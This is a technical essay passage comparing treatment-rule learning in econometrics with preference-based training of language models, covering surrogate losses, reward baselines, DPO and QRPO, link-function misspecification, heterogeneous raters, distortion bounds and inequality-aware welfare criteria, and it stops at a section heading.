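| Outcomes used | Total error if the rule gives the drug | Total error if it withholds the drug | Fitted rule |
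|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 12 | 20 | Give |
| With 10 added to each | 72 | 60 | Withhold |
| Residuals (outcome minus 3.5) | −9 | 6 | Give |

Adding 10 to every outcome reverses the fitted rule, even though it cannot change which treatment is better. Any constant above 4 reverses it, because three patients went untreated and two got the drug. With a very large constant, all the weights are nearly equal, and the method predicts the more common treatment.

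Empirical welfare maximization has the same weakness, but outcome-weighted learning makes it harder to avoid. The hinge loss stays convex only if all weights are nonnegative, so an analyst whose outcomes include negative numbers has to add a constant. Positive weights also let a flexible enough rule bring the error to zero by recommending to each patient the treatment that the patient already got, even though a randomized trial assigned that treatment by chance.

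Zhou, Mayer-Hamblett and colleagues (2015), in *Residual Weighted Learning for Estimating Individualized Treatment Rules*, solve both problems by subtracting a prediction g(X) from each outcome. With two treatments, the average of 1{A ≠ d(X)}/e(A | X) among patients with the same X is 1 for any policy d. Subtracting g(X) therefore lowers every policy's expected error by the same amount, E[g(X)], so the ranking of policies stays the same. The subtraction can greatly reduce the noise in a finite sample.

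The noise is lowest when g is the average outcome under whichever treatment the policy rejects. Nobody knows the best policy beforehand, so Zhou and colleagues use the midpoint between the average outcomes under the two treatments. In the example, the midpoint is (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5. Adding 10 to every outcome raises it to 13.5, so the residuals don't change. The midpoint also corrects for severity because it depends on X. An outcome of 5 may be good for a severe case and poor for a mild one.

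Some residuals are negative, and using them as weights makes the hinge loss non-convex. Zhou and colleagues switched to a different non-convex loss, so their optimization can stop at a local minimum. When a residual is negative, Zhou and Kosorok instead make the weight positive and reverse the recorded treatment, so that a patient who did badly on the drug counts as evidence for withholding it. Under the 0-1 loss, this doesn't change which policy is best, because a policy always disagrees with exactly one of the two labels. It also makes the hinge loss convex again, and in their simulations it made fitting 5 to 10 times faster. Other extensions handle sequences of decisions (backward outcome-weighted learning) and uncertain outcomes (certified rewards).

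### The chronic-depression trial

Zhao and colleagues illustrated the original method with a trial that Keller, McCullough and colleagues (2000) reported in *A Comparison of Nefazodone, the Cognitive Behavioral-Analysis System of Psychotherapy*. The trial randomly assigned 681 adults with chronic depression to 12 weeks of the drug nefazodone, psychotherapy, or both. Response rates were 48% for either treatment alone and 73% for the combination.

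The two single treatments had equal rates, but a personalized rule could still do better than either if different patients respond to each. Zhou and Kosorok looked for such rules among the 647 patients with complete data, using 50 characteristics recorded before treatment. They estimated the average Hamilton depression score under each rule on patients held out from the fitting. Lower scores are better, and every patient had started at 20 or more.

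| Method | Drug or psychotherapy | Drug or combination | Psychotherapy or combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalized linear regression | 16.30 | 11.20 | 10.95 |
| Random forest | 16.27 | 11.05 | 10.93 |
| Residual weighting, linear rule | 15.45 | 11.09 | 10.88 |
| Residual weighting with reversed labels, linear rule | 15.77 | 11.03 | 10.90 |

In this trial, the set of treatments on offer affected scores far more than the method for assigning them. In the choice between drug and psychotherapy, weighting by residuals gained less than a point over regression, and with curved rules it gained nothing. Adding the combination as an option lowered scores by about 5 points with every method.

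### Restricted rules

Fisher consistency assumes that f can take any sign for any patient. A policymaker who demands a simple or fair rule restricts f, and minimizing a surrogate loss can then select the wrong rule even with unlimited data.

Suppose a law requires that either everyone or no one get a drug. For a fifth of the population the average outcome is 9 with the drug and 1 without, and for the rest it is 3 with the drug and 7 without. Treating everyone gives a welfare of 4.2 and treating no one gives 5.8. An analyst fits scores that may differ in size between the groups but must have the same sign.

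| Rule | Welfare | Lowest hinge loss | Lowest logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 4.2 | 8.4 | 6.20 |
| Treat no one | 5.8 | 6.8 | 6.27 |

The logistic loss is lower when everyone is treated, even though welfare is also lower, by 1.6. Its penalty for treating a group wrongly grows faster than in proportion to the harm, so a large harm to a few people outweighs a moderate harm to many. The hinge loss's penalty is proportional to the harm, so its values for the two policies differ by 1.6, the same as the difference in welfare.

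Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov (2021) prove in *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning* that this holds in general. Of the commonly used surrogate losses, only the hinge loss always ranks the allowed policies correctly, and only if the scores are restricted in nothing but their signs. The set of such scores is usually not convex, so the computational advantage is usually lost. If the analyst also requires f to be linear, the hinge loss can fail too. The linear rules in the depression trial are therefore not guaranteed to be the best linear rules.

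Kitagawa and colleagues show that a smaller set of scores, kept between −1 and 1, is safe if it meets two conditions. First, treating everyone whose score reaches a cut-off must produce an allowed policy for every cut-off above −1 and up to 1, not only for a cut-off of zero. Second, for every allowed policy, the set must include the score that equals 1 for the people it treats and −1 for everyone else. If policies may only become more favourable as, say, need increases, letting f be any nondecreasing function within that range meets both conditions and makes the fit a linear program. Even then, the guarantee covers only an exact minimum. In one of their examples, scores whose hinge loss is arbitrarily close to the minimum have twice the error of the best allowed policy. Training that stops near the minimum, as gradient descent does, may not be good enough.

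### Responses with scores

Some training data for language models give each response a score R instead of comparing two responses. Raters may award one to five stars, and a program may report the share of tests that a piece of code passes. A simple way to use such data is to weight each response's log-likelihood by its score:

maximize Σ R · log π(a | x)

With two possible responses, this is outcome-weighted learning with the logistic loss, but without dividing by the propensity. If π(+1 | x) = σ(f(x)), then −log π(A | x) equals the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−A·f(x))).

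The method is just as sensitive to added constants. Even with unlimited data, the solution gives each response a probability proportional to its propensity times its average score. Two equally common responses with average scores of 8 and 4 get probabilities of 67% and 33%. If every score rises by 10, they get 56% and 44%, and with a very large constant the model only imitates whatever produced the data. A treatment rule uses only the sign of f, which stays right in large samples, but a language model samples its responses from these probabilities.

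Policy-gradient methods such as PPO avoid the problem by subtracting a baseline b(x), usually an estimate of the average score for the prompt. They adjust the model in the direction (R − b(x)) · ∇log π(a | x), averaged over responses the current model has just written. The average of ∇log π(a | x) over these responses is zero in expectation, because the model's probabilities always add up to 1. The baseline therefore reduces noise without changing the expected step, just as g(X) reduces noise without changing the ranking of policies.

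With a fixed set of old responses, this cancellation holds only while the model is identical to the one that generated them. Once the model changes, the baseline affects the solution. Responses that score below the baseline get negative weights, and the objective can improve without limit as their probabilities approach zero. Zhou and Kosorok's reversal of labels has no direct equivalent here, because a text has many alternatives and no single opposite.

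Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, offer a different solution, QRPO. They replace each score by its quantile q, the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. Adding a constant to all scores leaves q unchanged. For continuous scores, q is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference policy, so the constant Z(x) in the RLHF solution, which DPO can only cancel by comparing two responses, is now known exactly: Z = β(exp(1/β) − 1). The model can then learn from single responses by minimizing

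[ q − β log Z − β log( π(a | x) / ref(a | x) ) ]²

With β = 0.1, the ideal policy makes the top-scoring response 10 times as likely as before and a median one about one-fifteenth as likely. QRPO must estimate q, but 1 to 20 reference responses per prompt were enough in the experiments. Estimating Z directly from normally distributed scores would take about 10^40 responses.

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO and two related methods, SimPO (which adjusts for length) and REBEL (which fits differences in score). The chat columns show length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers. The coding column shows the average share of tests passed on LeetCode problems.

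| Method | Llama 8B, Magpie-Air data | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback data | Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air data | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback data | Llama 8B, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRPO | 50.6% | 49.8% | 44.4% | 38.8% | 32.7% |
| DPO | 47.7% | 39.4% | 42.1% | 38.8% | 30.2% |
| SimPO | 49.2% | 47.0% | 44.0% | 38.8% | 22.3% |
| REBEL | 46.3% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 31.5% | 26.1% |

QRPO's advantage is clearest for Llama and small or absent for Mistral. The coding experiment also included training only on correct solutions, which amounts to weighting the log-likelihood by 1 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones. That model passed 18.8% of tests, down from 20.9% before training.

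Matrenok and colleagues found less bias towards long answers with QRPO and REBEL than with DPO and SimPO. However, QRPO's win rate for Llama on UltraFeedback was 65.6% before correcting for length, so length may explain much of that lead. Quantiles also discard information that matters for welfare. If nearly all responses to a prompt are equally good, their q values still range from 0 to 1, and the model learns to strongly prefer some of them for a negligible benefit.

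### DPO's loss as a surrogate

DPO minimizes log(1 + exp(−m)), where the margin m is β times the difference between log(π/ref) for the preferred response and for the rejected one. A positive margin means training has moved the model towards the rater's choice. The loss can therefore serve as a surrogate for the share of comparisons in which the model moved the wrong way.

It also has the logistic loss's weakness under restrictions. Suppose raters prefer the shorter answer in 90% of comparisons on a fifth of prompts and in 30% on the rest. A developer requires the model to shift in the same direction on every prompt, towards either shorter or longer answers, but lets the size of the shift vary between prompts. These numbers are the drug example's divided by 10, so the logistic loss again favours short answers, although raters prefer the longer answer in 58% of all comparisons.

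A treatment rule ignores the size of the score, but in a language model the size determines how often the model gives each response. If a share p of raters prefers one response to another, the ideal margin under the logistic loss is log(p/(1 − p)), which in the Bradley-Terry model is the difference in reward. Under the hinge loss, the ideal margin is 1 whether 51% or 99% of raters prefer that response. The hinge loss is the safest for choosing among restricted treatment rules, but it would fail to capture the strength of preference that DPO is meant to learn.

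DPO also gives every comparison the same weight, however much is at stake, and it uses no propensities. Its margins equal differences in reward only if raters' choices follow a logistic link function, but real raters' link function may be different and unknown.

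## What comparisons reveal about welfare, and what they hide

Studies of treatments usually measure outcomes in units that an analyst can add up, such as dollars earned or months survived. Suppose a training programme raises the earnings of 70% of people by $1,000 and lowers those of the other 30% by $3,000. The average effect is a loss of $200. A large randomised trial will show this loss, because the average of the individual effects equals the difference in average earnings between the treated and control groups.

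A rater who compares two responses says which one they prefer, but not by how much. We can infer the size of the difference only from how reliably people choose one response over the other, and converting that reliability into an amount requires a link function. If raters also differ in what they want, their choices mix the strength of preferences with the number of people who hold them.

### When all raters share one reward

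Suppose raters agree on how good each response is and differ only in random noise. If response A beats response B in 73% of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model infers a reward gap of 1. A probit link, which assumes normally distributed noise, gives 0.62 from the same data. Because links differ in shape and not only by a constant factor, the choice of link affects which inferred gaps are large, as well as the unit they are measured in.

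*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) simulates raters whose link function is the average of two logistic curves shifted in opposite directions. At the largest shift tested, these raters hardly notice small differences but seldom miss large ones.

| True gap | Share choosing the better response | Gap inferred by Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.9% | 0.04 |
| 1 | 56.0% | 0.24 |
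| 2 | 94.0% | 2.76 |

When the true gap doubles from 1 to 2, the inferred gap grows more than elevenfold. Suppose a developer allows a small average KL divergence across prompts, half with a true gap of 1 and half with a true gap of 2, and the reference policy gives both responses equal probability. About 99% of the allowed divergence would go to the prompts with the larger gap, but the correct share is 80%.

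Kallus's remedy is to learn the policy without choosing a link. As in DPO, the difference in reward between two responses is β times the difference in h(x, a) = log( π*(a | x) / ref(a | x) ), so

P(a beats b | x) = Φ(β · t) = Ψ(t), with t = h(x, a) − h(x, b)

Φ is the raters' true link. DPO assumes it is logistic, while Kallus lets Ψ be any increasing function with values between 0 and 1. Econometricians call this a *single-index model*, because the prompt and the two responses affect the choice only through one number, t. They have mostly used these models to estimate a few coefficients in people's utility functions. Kallus needs to estimate only the policy, which requires less information.

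Since β is absorbed into the unknown Ψ, the scale of the reward can't be learned from the data. A developer needs to know that scale to set the strength of a KL penalty, but not to set a KL budget. In the earlier example with three responses, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1 gave a policy with a divergence of 0.30 from the reference. In units a tenth the size, the same rewards are 0, 10 and 20, and a penalty with β = 1 puts over 99.9% of the probability on the third response. With a budget of 0.30, the developer instead raises β to 10 to bring the divergence within the budget, which gives the original policy.

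The guarantee requires a budget tight enough that always giving the best response would exceed it. The policy class must also contain the best policy within the budget; Kallus has no guarantee for classes that only come close. The data must cover the pairs that the reference policy can produce, which holds automatically if both responses come from that policy. The theorem that turns accuracy about t into accuracy about the policy also assumes that every response the reference policy can give has at least some minimum probability. For long texts that minimum is tiny, so the theorem's unspecified constant may be too large for the theorem to be useful.

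The comparisons must also determine the shape of the link, which is possible because reward gaps add up. Suppose the simulated raters above compare three responses with true rewards 0, 1 and 2. The better response wins 56.0% of comparisons when the rewards differ by 1 and 94.0% when they differ by 2. The link must therefore map some gap to 56.0% and twice that gap to 94.0%. A logistic link that fits the first figure would put the second at only 61.7%. With a rich enough set of such triples, the data determine the whole curve except for the unit in which gaps are measured.

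For real raters, the most important condition is that the noise has the same distribution for every prompt and every pair of responses. If the distribution varies, Kallus explains, the data generally show only which response is better, not the relative sizes of the gaps in reward, unless the reward has a simple form such as a weighted sum of features. Manski studied this weaker model in 1975, long before his work on treatment rules.

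Kallus gives three ways to fit the model:

- *Profiling* finds, for each candidate policy, the increasing curve that best predicts choices from t, and picks the policy with the best fit. The objective is rough and hard to optimise, and the proof gives no rate of convergence.
- *Orthogonalisation* estimates the curve by averaging the choices in pairs with similar t. Errors in the curve have only a second-order effect on the policy. The method cannot distinguish a ranking from its reverse, so a final check against the choices sets the sign.
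- *Ranking* compares pairs with other pairs, and asks that t be higher where the first response won than where it lost. It needs no estimate of the curve but can converge much more slowly, at the rate n^(−1/12) instead of n^(−1/4) in one case that Kallus works out.

In a simulation with ten possible responses and 1,000 comparisons, all the methods did well with a logistic link. As the link moved away from logistic, DPO and the ranking method, whose practical version uses a logistic loss, earned less reward for the same KL budget. Profiling was weaker but roughly steady, and orthogonalisation did best throughout. Kallus also trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on pairs of responses to 5,000 prompts, using another model's scores as the true reward. DPO again did worse as the link changed, but ranking was the most stable method, and profiling and orthogonalisation were noisy. Kallus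 advises reading these results qualitatively because there were only four repetitions. The experiments show that a wrong link can make methods perform worse, but they don't measure how far real raters are from the logistic link, and every simulated rater has the same underlying reward.

### When raters want different things

Now let 70% of raters prefer A by 1 unit and 30% prefer B by 3, with each rater following the Bradley-Terry model.

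| Raters | Share | Utility of A minus utility of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 70% | 1 | 73.1% |
| Minority | 30% | −3 | 4.7% |
| Average | | −0.2 | 52.6% |

Average utility favours B by 0.2, but A wins 52.6% of comparisons, and a reward model fitted to them favours A by log(0.526/0.474), or about 0.10. A population in which everybody prefers A by that amount would produce the same data. A is better in that population, so no method can pick the better option in both populations from these comparisons alone, however many it has.

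The error comes from the curvature of the logistic link. The minority's gap is three times the majority's, but it moves the chance of choosing A only about twice as far from 50%. Making the minority's preference even stronger hardly helps. If they prefer B by 30 units, average utility favours B by 8.3, but A still wins 51.2% of comparisons. If all the original gaps were a tenth as large, B would win 50.5%, because the logistic curve is nearly straight around zero. Smaller gaps also make raters less consistent, so inconsistent raters are better than consistent ones for finding which option has the higher average utility.

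Leaving the link unspecified does not help either. If choices depended on average utility through a common increasing link, B would win more than half the time, but it wins 47.4%. Kallus's model can treat personal differences as noise only if they have the same distribution for every pair. Whether comparisons can stand in for measured outcomes depends on this assumption, which is hard to believe for a chatbot because its users may agree about arithmetic but disagree about politics.

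Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a hypothetical case with the same structure. A chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so training on their choices makes the chatbot mention it less. This benefits the majority a little but greatly harms the students who need the grant.

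Several proofs generalise the example. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that one can always construct such a pair of populations unless the link is a straight line. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that even with two Bradley-Terry raters and unlimited data, every algorithm's estimate can be arbitrarily far from the average reward, after allowing for an added constant. For example, suppose A wins 60% of comparisons overall. Both raters may prefer A by 0.41, or one may prefer A by 20 and the other B by 1.39, which makes the average gap 9.3 instead of 0.41.

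With two equally common raters and two responses, the error affects only the size of the average gap. The win rate still gives the correct sign, because the logistic curve is symmetric for gains and losses. The win rate can put the responses in the wrong order only if the population is lopsided, as in the 70/30 case.

### What the fitted reward ranks

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when a Bradley-Terry model can give each response its own reward, the fitted rewards rank responses by *Borda count* rather than average utility. A response's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. The ranking follows Borda count because, at the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, and a response with a higher reward always has a higher predicted average. Halpern and colleagues trace the equality of predicted and actual win rates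 to Zermelo, and Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it.

A Borda count depends on the competition, as an example by Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, illustrates. Two equally common types of user assign these rewards to three responses:

| Response | Type 1 | Type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 5 |
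| Third | 4 | 4 | 4 |

When the third response makes up 2% of the responses that developers sample for comparison, DPO ranks the second response above the first, which matches their average rewards. At 4%, DPO reverses that order, even though the users are the same, every pair appears in the data, and the amount of data is unlimited. In a drug trial, enrolling more people in a third arm would not change which of the other two drugs does better on average.

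Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for each group of respondents to Pew Research Center surveys, then looked for the same effect in 1,519 survey questions. Changing how often each answer option appears in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to alter the ranking.

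Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted reward does rank responses by average utility if personal deviations from the average are independent across responses and have the same well-behaved distribution for each. They also point out that giving little weight to extreme preferences may be desirable, since a system that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous. But Borda count gives raters a reason to misreport, because ranking a rival response last can help their favourite.

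Hidden disagreement can also come from the instructions given to raters. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters judged which response was more helpful in half of the comparisons and which was more harmless in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4% of these prompts, the one trained on harmlessness for 3.7%, and the one trained on both for 25.1%.

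They then fitted a range of possible utilities to each response instead of a single number. Ranking responses by the bottom of that range lowered the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The impossibility results still apply to this method. It gets information about disagreement by assuming that the utilities of the two responses vary independently, and the single pair in the 70/30 case would give it no such information.

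### How much welfare a method can lose

A method that cannot always find the best response might still guarantee a good one. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, put all utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that each rater prefers a to b with probability σ( η · (u(a) − u(b)) ). A larger η means more consistent choices, and everyone has the same η. The *distortion* of a method is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method delivers, for the least favourable population and with unlimited data. If each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

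D = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

The proof uses a population in which a small minority has utility 1 for one special response and 0 for all others, while the majority slightly prefers every other response to the special one. The minority is just large enough that choices between any two responses split evenly. The data are then the same whichever response is special, so no method can identify it except by chance.

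*Nash learning from human feedback* attains this bound. It skips the reward model and looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats in more than half of comparisons. The learned policy must therefore win at least half of its comparisons with the policy that has the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues bound the logistic curve by straight lines, which turns this fact about win rates into one about average utilities W:

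0 ≤ win rate − 1/2 ≤ η · ( W(learned)/4 − ℓ · W(best) ), with ℓ = ( σ(η) − 1/2 ) / η

Rearranging gives W(best)/W(learned) ≤ 1/(4ℓ), which equals D. For RLHF without a KL constraint, they prove only the upper bound D².

| η | D: best possible guarantee, attained by Nash learning | D²: upper bound for RLHF without a KL constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.66 | 2.75 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
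| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The 70/30 case fits this framework with η = 3, which makes the largest gap 1. If each person's less preferred response has utility 0, the averages are 0.233 for A and 0.3 for B, so choosing A gives a ratio of 1.29. Nash learning also chooses A, since A wins more than half of comparisons. Its guarantee only limits the loss. The ratio also depends on where zero lies, which cannot be inferred from comparisons. If the majority's utilities are 1 and 2/3 instead of 1/3 and 0, choosing A gives a ratio of only 1.10.

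With a KL constraint, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially in η, while Nash learning keeps its guarantee. The example that shows this growth is rather special, because raters mostly see a response that the reference policy almost never gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the compared responses come from the reference policy, as in the usual pipeline.

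Knowing who the user is can help more than a better way of combining votes. If a chatbot could recognise the two groups in the 70/30 case, it would give A to the majority and B to the minority. Average utility would be 0.7 higher than if everyone got B, and 0.9 higher than if everyone got A. Finding this rule requires knowing only which option each group prefers, so nobody has to weigh one group's gain against the other's loss. Treatment choice uses patient characteristics in the same way.

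In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend the bound D to every group in a list at once, even if the groups overlap and each user makes one comparison. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite response that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1. They tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, training it on one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning.

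### When disagreement is symmetric

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that comparisons do reveal the order of average utilities if individual utilities vary symmetrically around the average. With these deviations held fixed, A's win rate rises as its average utility increases relative to B's. When the averages are equal, every rater who prefers A by some amount has a counterpart who prefers B by the same amount, and their chances of choosing A average 1/2. So A wins more than half of comparisons if and only if its average utility is higher.

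Under the same condition, ordinary logistic fitting can still go wrong when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Aouad and colleagues show that, if the feature differences between responses are normally distributed, the fitted weights are proportional to an average of the raters' own weights in which each rater counts in proportion to the variance of their choices. The raters who care most or know most therefore count least, because their choices vary least. For a single pair, the variance is 0.197 when the rater's rewards for the two responses differ by 1, and 0.045 when they differ by 3.

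The *sign estimator* instead chooses the reward function whose ranking agrees with the most recorded choices. This means minimizing the 0-1 loss, a computationally difficult problem that outcome-weighted learning avoided by using a smooth surrogate. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the estimator finds the direction of the average weights, with an error that shrinks at the rate n^(−1/3). It doesn't find their scale, which a developer with a KL budget doesn't need.

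Aouad and colleagues tested the estimator on simulated personas modelled on real users, without imposing symmetry. The angle between the estimated and true average weights fell from 63° with standard fitting to 41°, and disagreement with the population's true preferences fell from 12% to 8%. That is a useful gain from changing one loss function, though disagreements among simulated personas may be more regular than those among real people.

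Symmetry does not hold in the 70/30 case, where the majority lies 1.2 above the average gap and the minority 2.8 below it, and the sign estimator picks A like the other methods. It does not hold for the Pell Grant either, because a large benefit for a few people and a small nuisance for many make the distribution of gaps asymmetric. Such cases are the main reason to prefer average utility to a majority vote.

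### Several labels from each rater

The impossibility results concern anonymous data in which nobody knows which choices came from the same person. Suppose each rater in the 70/30 case judges the pair twice, with fresh noise each time. The chance of choosing A both times is 37.5%. In the uniform population with a gap of 0.10 it is 27.7%, so repeated choices distinguish the two populations.

Shirali and colleagues use this kind of information to correct DPO. They train a model to predict how two choices by the same person are related, use it to estimate how much utility gaps vary between people, and add a term for this variance to DPO's likelihood. Raters need not judge the same pair twice, because the model generalises from one pair to another. In a simulation with three types of user, the correction moved the policy towards the one that maximises average reward.

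The correction does not always help. In the 70/30 case, applying it at the strength the theory suggests raises the estimated gap in favour of A from 0.10 to 0.17, further from the true gap of 0.2 in favour of B. The correction accounts for the spread of preferences, but the error in this case comes from their lopsidedness.

If every type of user labels every pair, an exact solution exists. Multiplying the types' Bradley-Terry odds gives

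P(all choose A) / P(all choose B) = exp( sum of the types' utility gaps )

Fitting DPO only to the unanimous pairs, with its margin multiplied by the number of types, therefore recovers the policy that is best for the average. In a panel of seven majority raters and three minority raters, the gaps add up to 7 − 9 = −2, so B, the right answer, wins 88% of the unanimous verdicts. But such a panel is unanimous on only about one in 10,000 pairs.

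Shirali and colleagues prove that methods that train the policy directly on the labels cannot avoid this waste when there are more than three types. Any loss of this kind that yields the right policy must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. Fitting a separate reward model to each type and averaging the results avoids the waste but requires training and storing more models.

An experiment on Llama-3-8B tested the unanimity method with three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. The share of test pairs on which DPO agreed with the average reward rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. The training data came from resampling the types' choices for each pair until all three agreed, and the comparison does not count the discarded labels.

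Halpern and colleagues survey less demanding options. If utility is a weighted sum of features, two comparisons per person can identify the whole distribution of preferences, under some further conditions. Asking raters to pick the best of three responses also reveals more than asking them to compare two, and the time a rater takes to decide may indicate how strong the preference is.

### Choosing the unit

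A welfare economist might reply that this problem is not specific to ratings. Adding up earnings assumes that a dollar is worth the same to everyone, and adding up months of survival assumes the same of a month. Economists have not discovered how to compare one person's welfare with another's, so they assume a comparison when they choose the unit of the outcome.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) justifies adding up utilities with a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. If society's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, then social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights, and in the paper's framework the planner supplies them.

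The reply is right, and it applies to the 70/30 case itself. Its unit comes from the noise in people's choices: a gap of 3 means that a rater picks B about 95% of the time. If the minority raters are simply more careful, and their choices are a third as noisy for the same difference in welfare, their true gap is 1 and A is better on average. Labelling the same pair a thousand times would not reveal which reading is correct. The answer depends on the unit:

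| Unit | Majority's preference for A | Minority's preference for A | Average | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal noise for everyone | 1 | −3 | −0.2 | B |
| Equal distance between each person's best and worst response | 1 | −1 | 0.4 | A |
| Chance of choosing A minus chance of choosing B | 0.46 | −0.91 | 0.05 | A |

Gölz and colleagues assume equal noise and utilities between 0 and 1, so their distortion bounds measure losses in a unit that someone could reasonably reject.

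In a treatment study, once an economist has chosen dollars as the unit, a randomised trial determines the average effect, and a critic who thinks a dollar matters more to the poor can reweight the same records. But anonymous single comparisons do not determine the average even after a developer has chosen equal noise as the unit. Of the units in the table, only the last gives an average that such data can determine.

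When votes are counted this way, the outcome is a number that raters supply, so the theory of empirical welfare maximization applies as it would to any other outcome between 0 and 1. But strong preferences count for little more than moderate ones, and the result depends on which responses are compared. A developer who wants the strength of preferences to count has to measure it. Star ratings can do this, since Siththaranjan and colleagues show that least-squares regression on reported utilities recovers their average even when raters disagree. The developer then has to defend the assumption that one person's extra star is worth as much as another's.

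## Inequality and fairness between groups

A planner who has chosen a unit of welfare may still not want to maximize its average. Fan, Qi and Xu (2025), in *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare*, describe a diabetes drug that helps the many people at low risk and harms those at high risk. Giving it to most people improves average health but makes the sickest sicker. Economists respond either by giving more weight to low outcomes, whoever has them, or by examining how specific groups, such as women and men, each fare.

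### Giving more weight to low outcomes

Suppose a planner can choose among policies P, Q and R. Under each policy, the table sorts the population into quarters, from the lowest outcomes to the highest.

| Policy | Outcomes of the four quarters | Average | Rank-weighted | Average of worst-off quarter | Average of worst-off half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2, 4, 8, 14 | 7 | 4.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Q | 2, 6, 8, 8 | 6 | 4.75 | 2 | 4 |
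| R | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4.5 | 3.88 | 3 | 3.5 |

The average favours P, but *rank-weighted* (or equality-minded) welfare favours Q. It multiplies each outcome by a weight that falls with the person's rank. If t runs from 0 for the worst-off person to 1 for the best-off, and y(t) is the outcome at rank t, the standard Gini version is

∫ 2(1 − t) · y(t) dt

For four quarters the weights are 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, so Q's score is (7·2 + 5·6 + 3·8 + 1·8)/16 = 4.75. Kitagawa and Tetenov extended empirical welfare maximization to this family of criteria in 2021, and Opocher notes that worst-case regret still shrinks at the rate √(v/n).

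Fan and colleagues instead average over the worst-off share α of the population. This criterion selects R when α = 1/4 and Q when α = 1/2. Setting α = 1 gives the ordinary average, while an α close to zero means maximizing the lowest outcome, similar to the view of the philosopher John Rawls. The criterion ignores inequality within the worst-off share. For example, transferring one point from P's second quarter to its first leaves the average of the worst-off half at 3, but raises rank-weighted welfare by 0.125.

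A trial that identifies the average identifies these criteria too. The inverse-propensity identity works for any function of the outcome, including an indicator that the outcome lies below some value, so it gives the whole distribution of outcomes under a policy. For the worst-off average, Fan and colleagues use a convenient form:

W_α(d) = max over η of { η + E[ min(Y(d(X)) − η, 0) ] / α }

For Q and α = 1/2, a cut-off of η = 6 gives the maximum, 6 + 2·(−4/4) = 4. With η fixed, the expression contains only an ordinary average, so they search for the policy and the cut-off together. Their bound on regret is again of order √(v/n), but grows as α shrinks, because only a share α of the sample informs the estimate. In the job-training data, they found that policies aimed at the bottom 25% or 30% did well under a range of criteria, while policies aimed at the bottom 80% could leave the bottom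 quarter much worse off.

A planner can also maximize a quantile, such as the median, but the median would not change if the worst-off quarter fell from 2 to 0. *Data-Automated Policy Learning for Nonlinear Welfare* (Ai, Wu and Zhang, 2026) treats all these criteria in one framework. It defines welfare as the average of a function that may depend on a person's outcome and characteristics, and on features of the outcome distribution that the policy changes. A planner who only thinks an extra dollar matters less to the rich doesn't need this framework, and can instead maximize the average of a redefined outcome, such as the logarithm of earnings.

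The general framework also allows measures that are easy to misuse. One of Ai and colleagues' examples divides the average for the worse-off half by the overall average. This ratio can rise simply because better-off people lose. It is 0.43 for P, 0.67 for Q and 0.78 for R, so it ranks R first, although the worse-off half has more under Q.

These criteria all concern people's final outcomes, whereas Cui and Han (2025), in *Policy Learning with Distributional Welfare*, consider who gains and who loses. They judge a treatment by a quantile of the individual effects Y(1) − Y(0) among similar people. A prudent planner who chooses the 10% quantile treats a group only if at most about 10% of its members would be harmed, and choosing the median amounts to a majority vote. Even a perfect trial can't identify these quantiles, because nobody is observed both with and without treatment. If untreated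 patients score 0 or 2 equally often and treated patients score 1 or 3 equally often, everyone may have gained 1, or half may have gained 3 while the others lost 1. Cui and Han therefore minimize the worst-case regret over all distributions of individual effects that fit the data.

A rater, by contrast, sees both responses, so comparisons contain direct evidence on how many people prefer each one, which a drug trial can't provide. This evidence is imperfect because ratings are noisy. If 55% of raters prefer A by 0.1 and 45% prefer B by 3, A wins only 31% of Bradley-Terry comparisons.

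### The frontier first, then fairness

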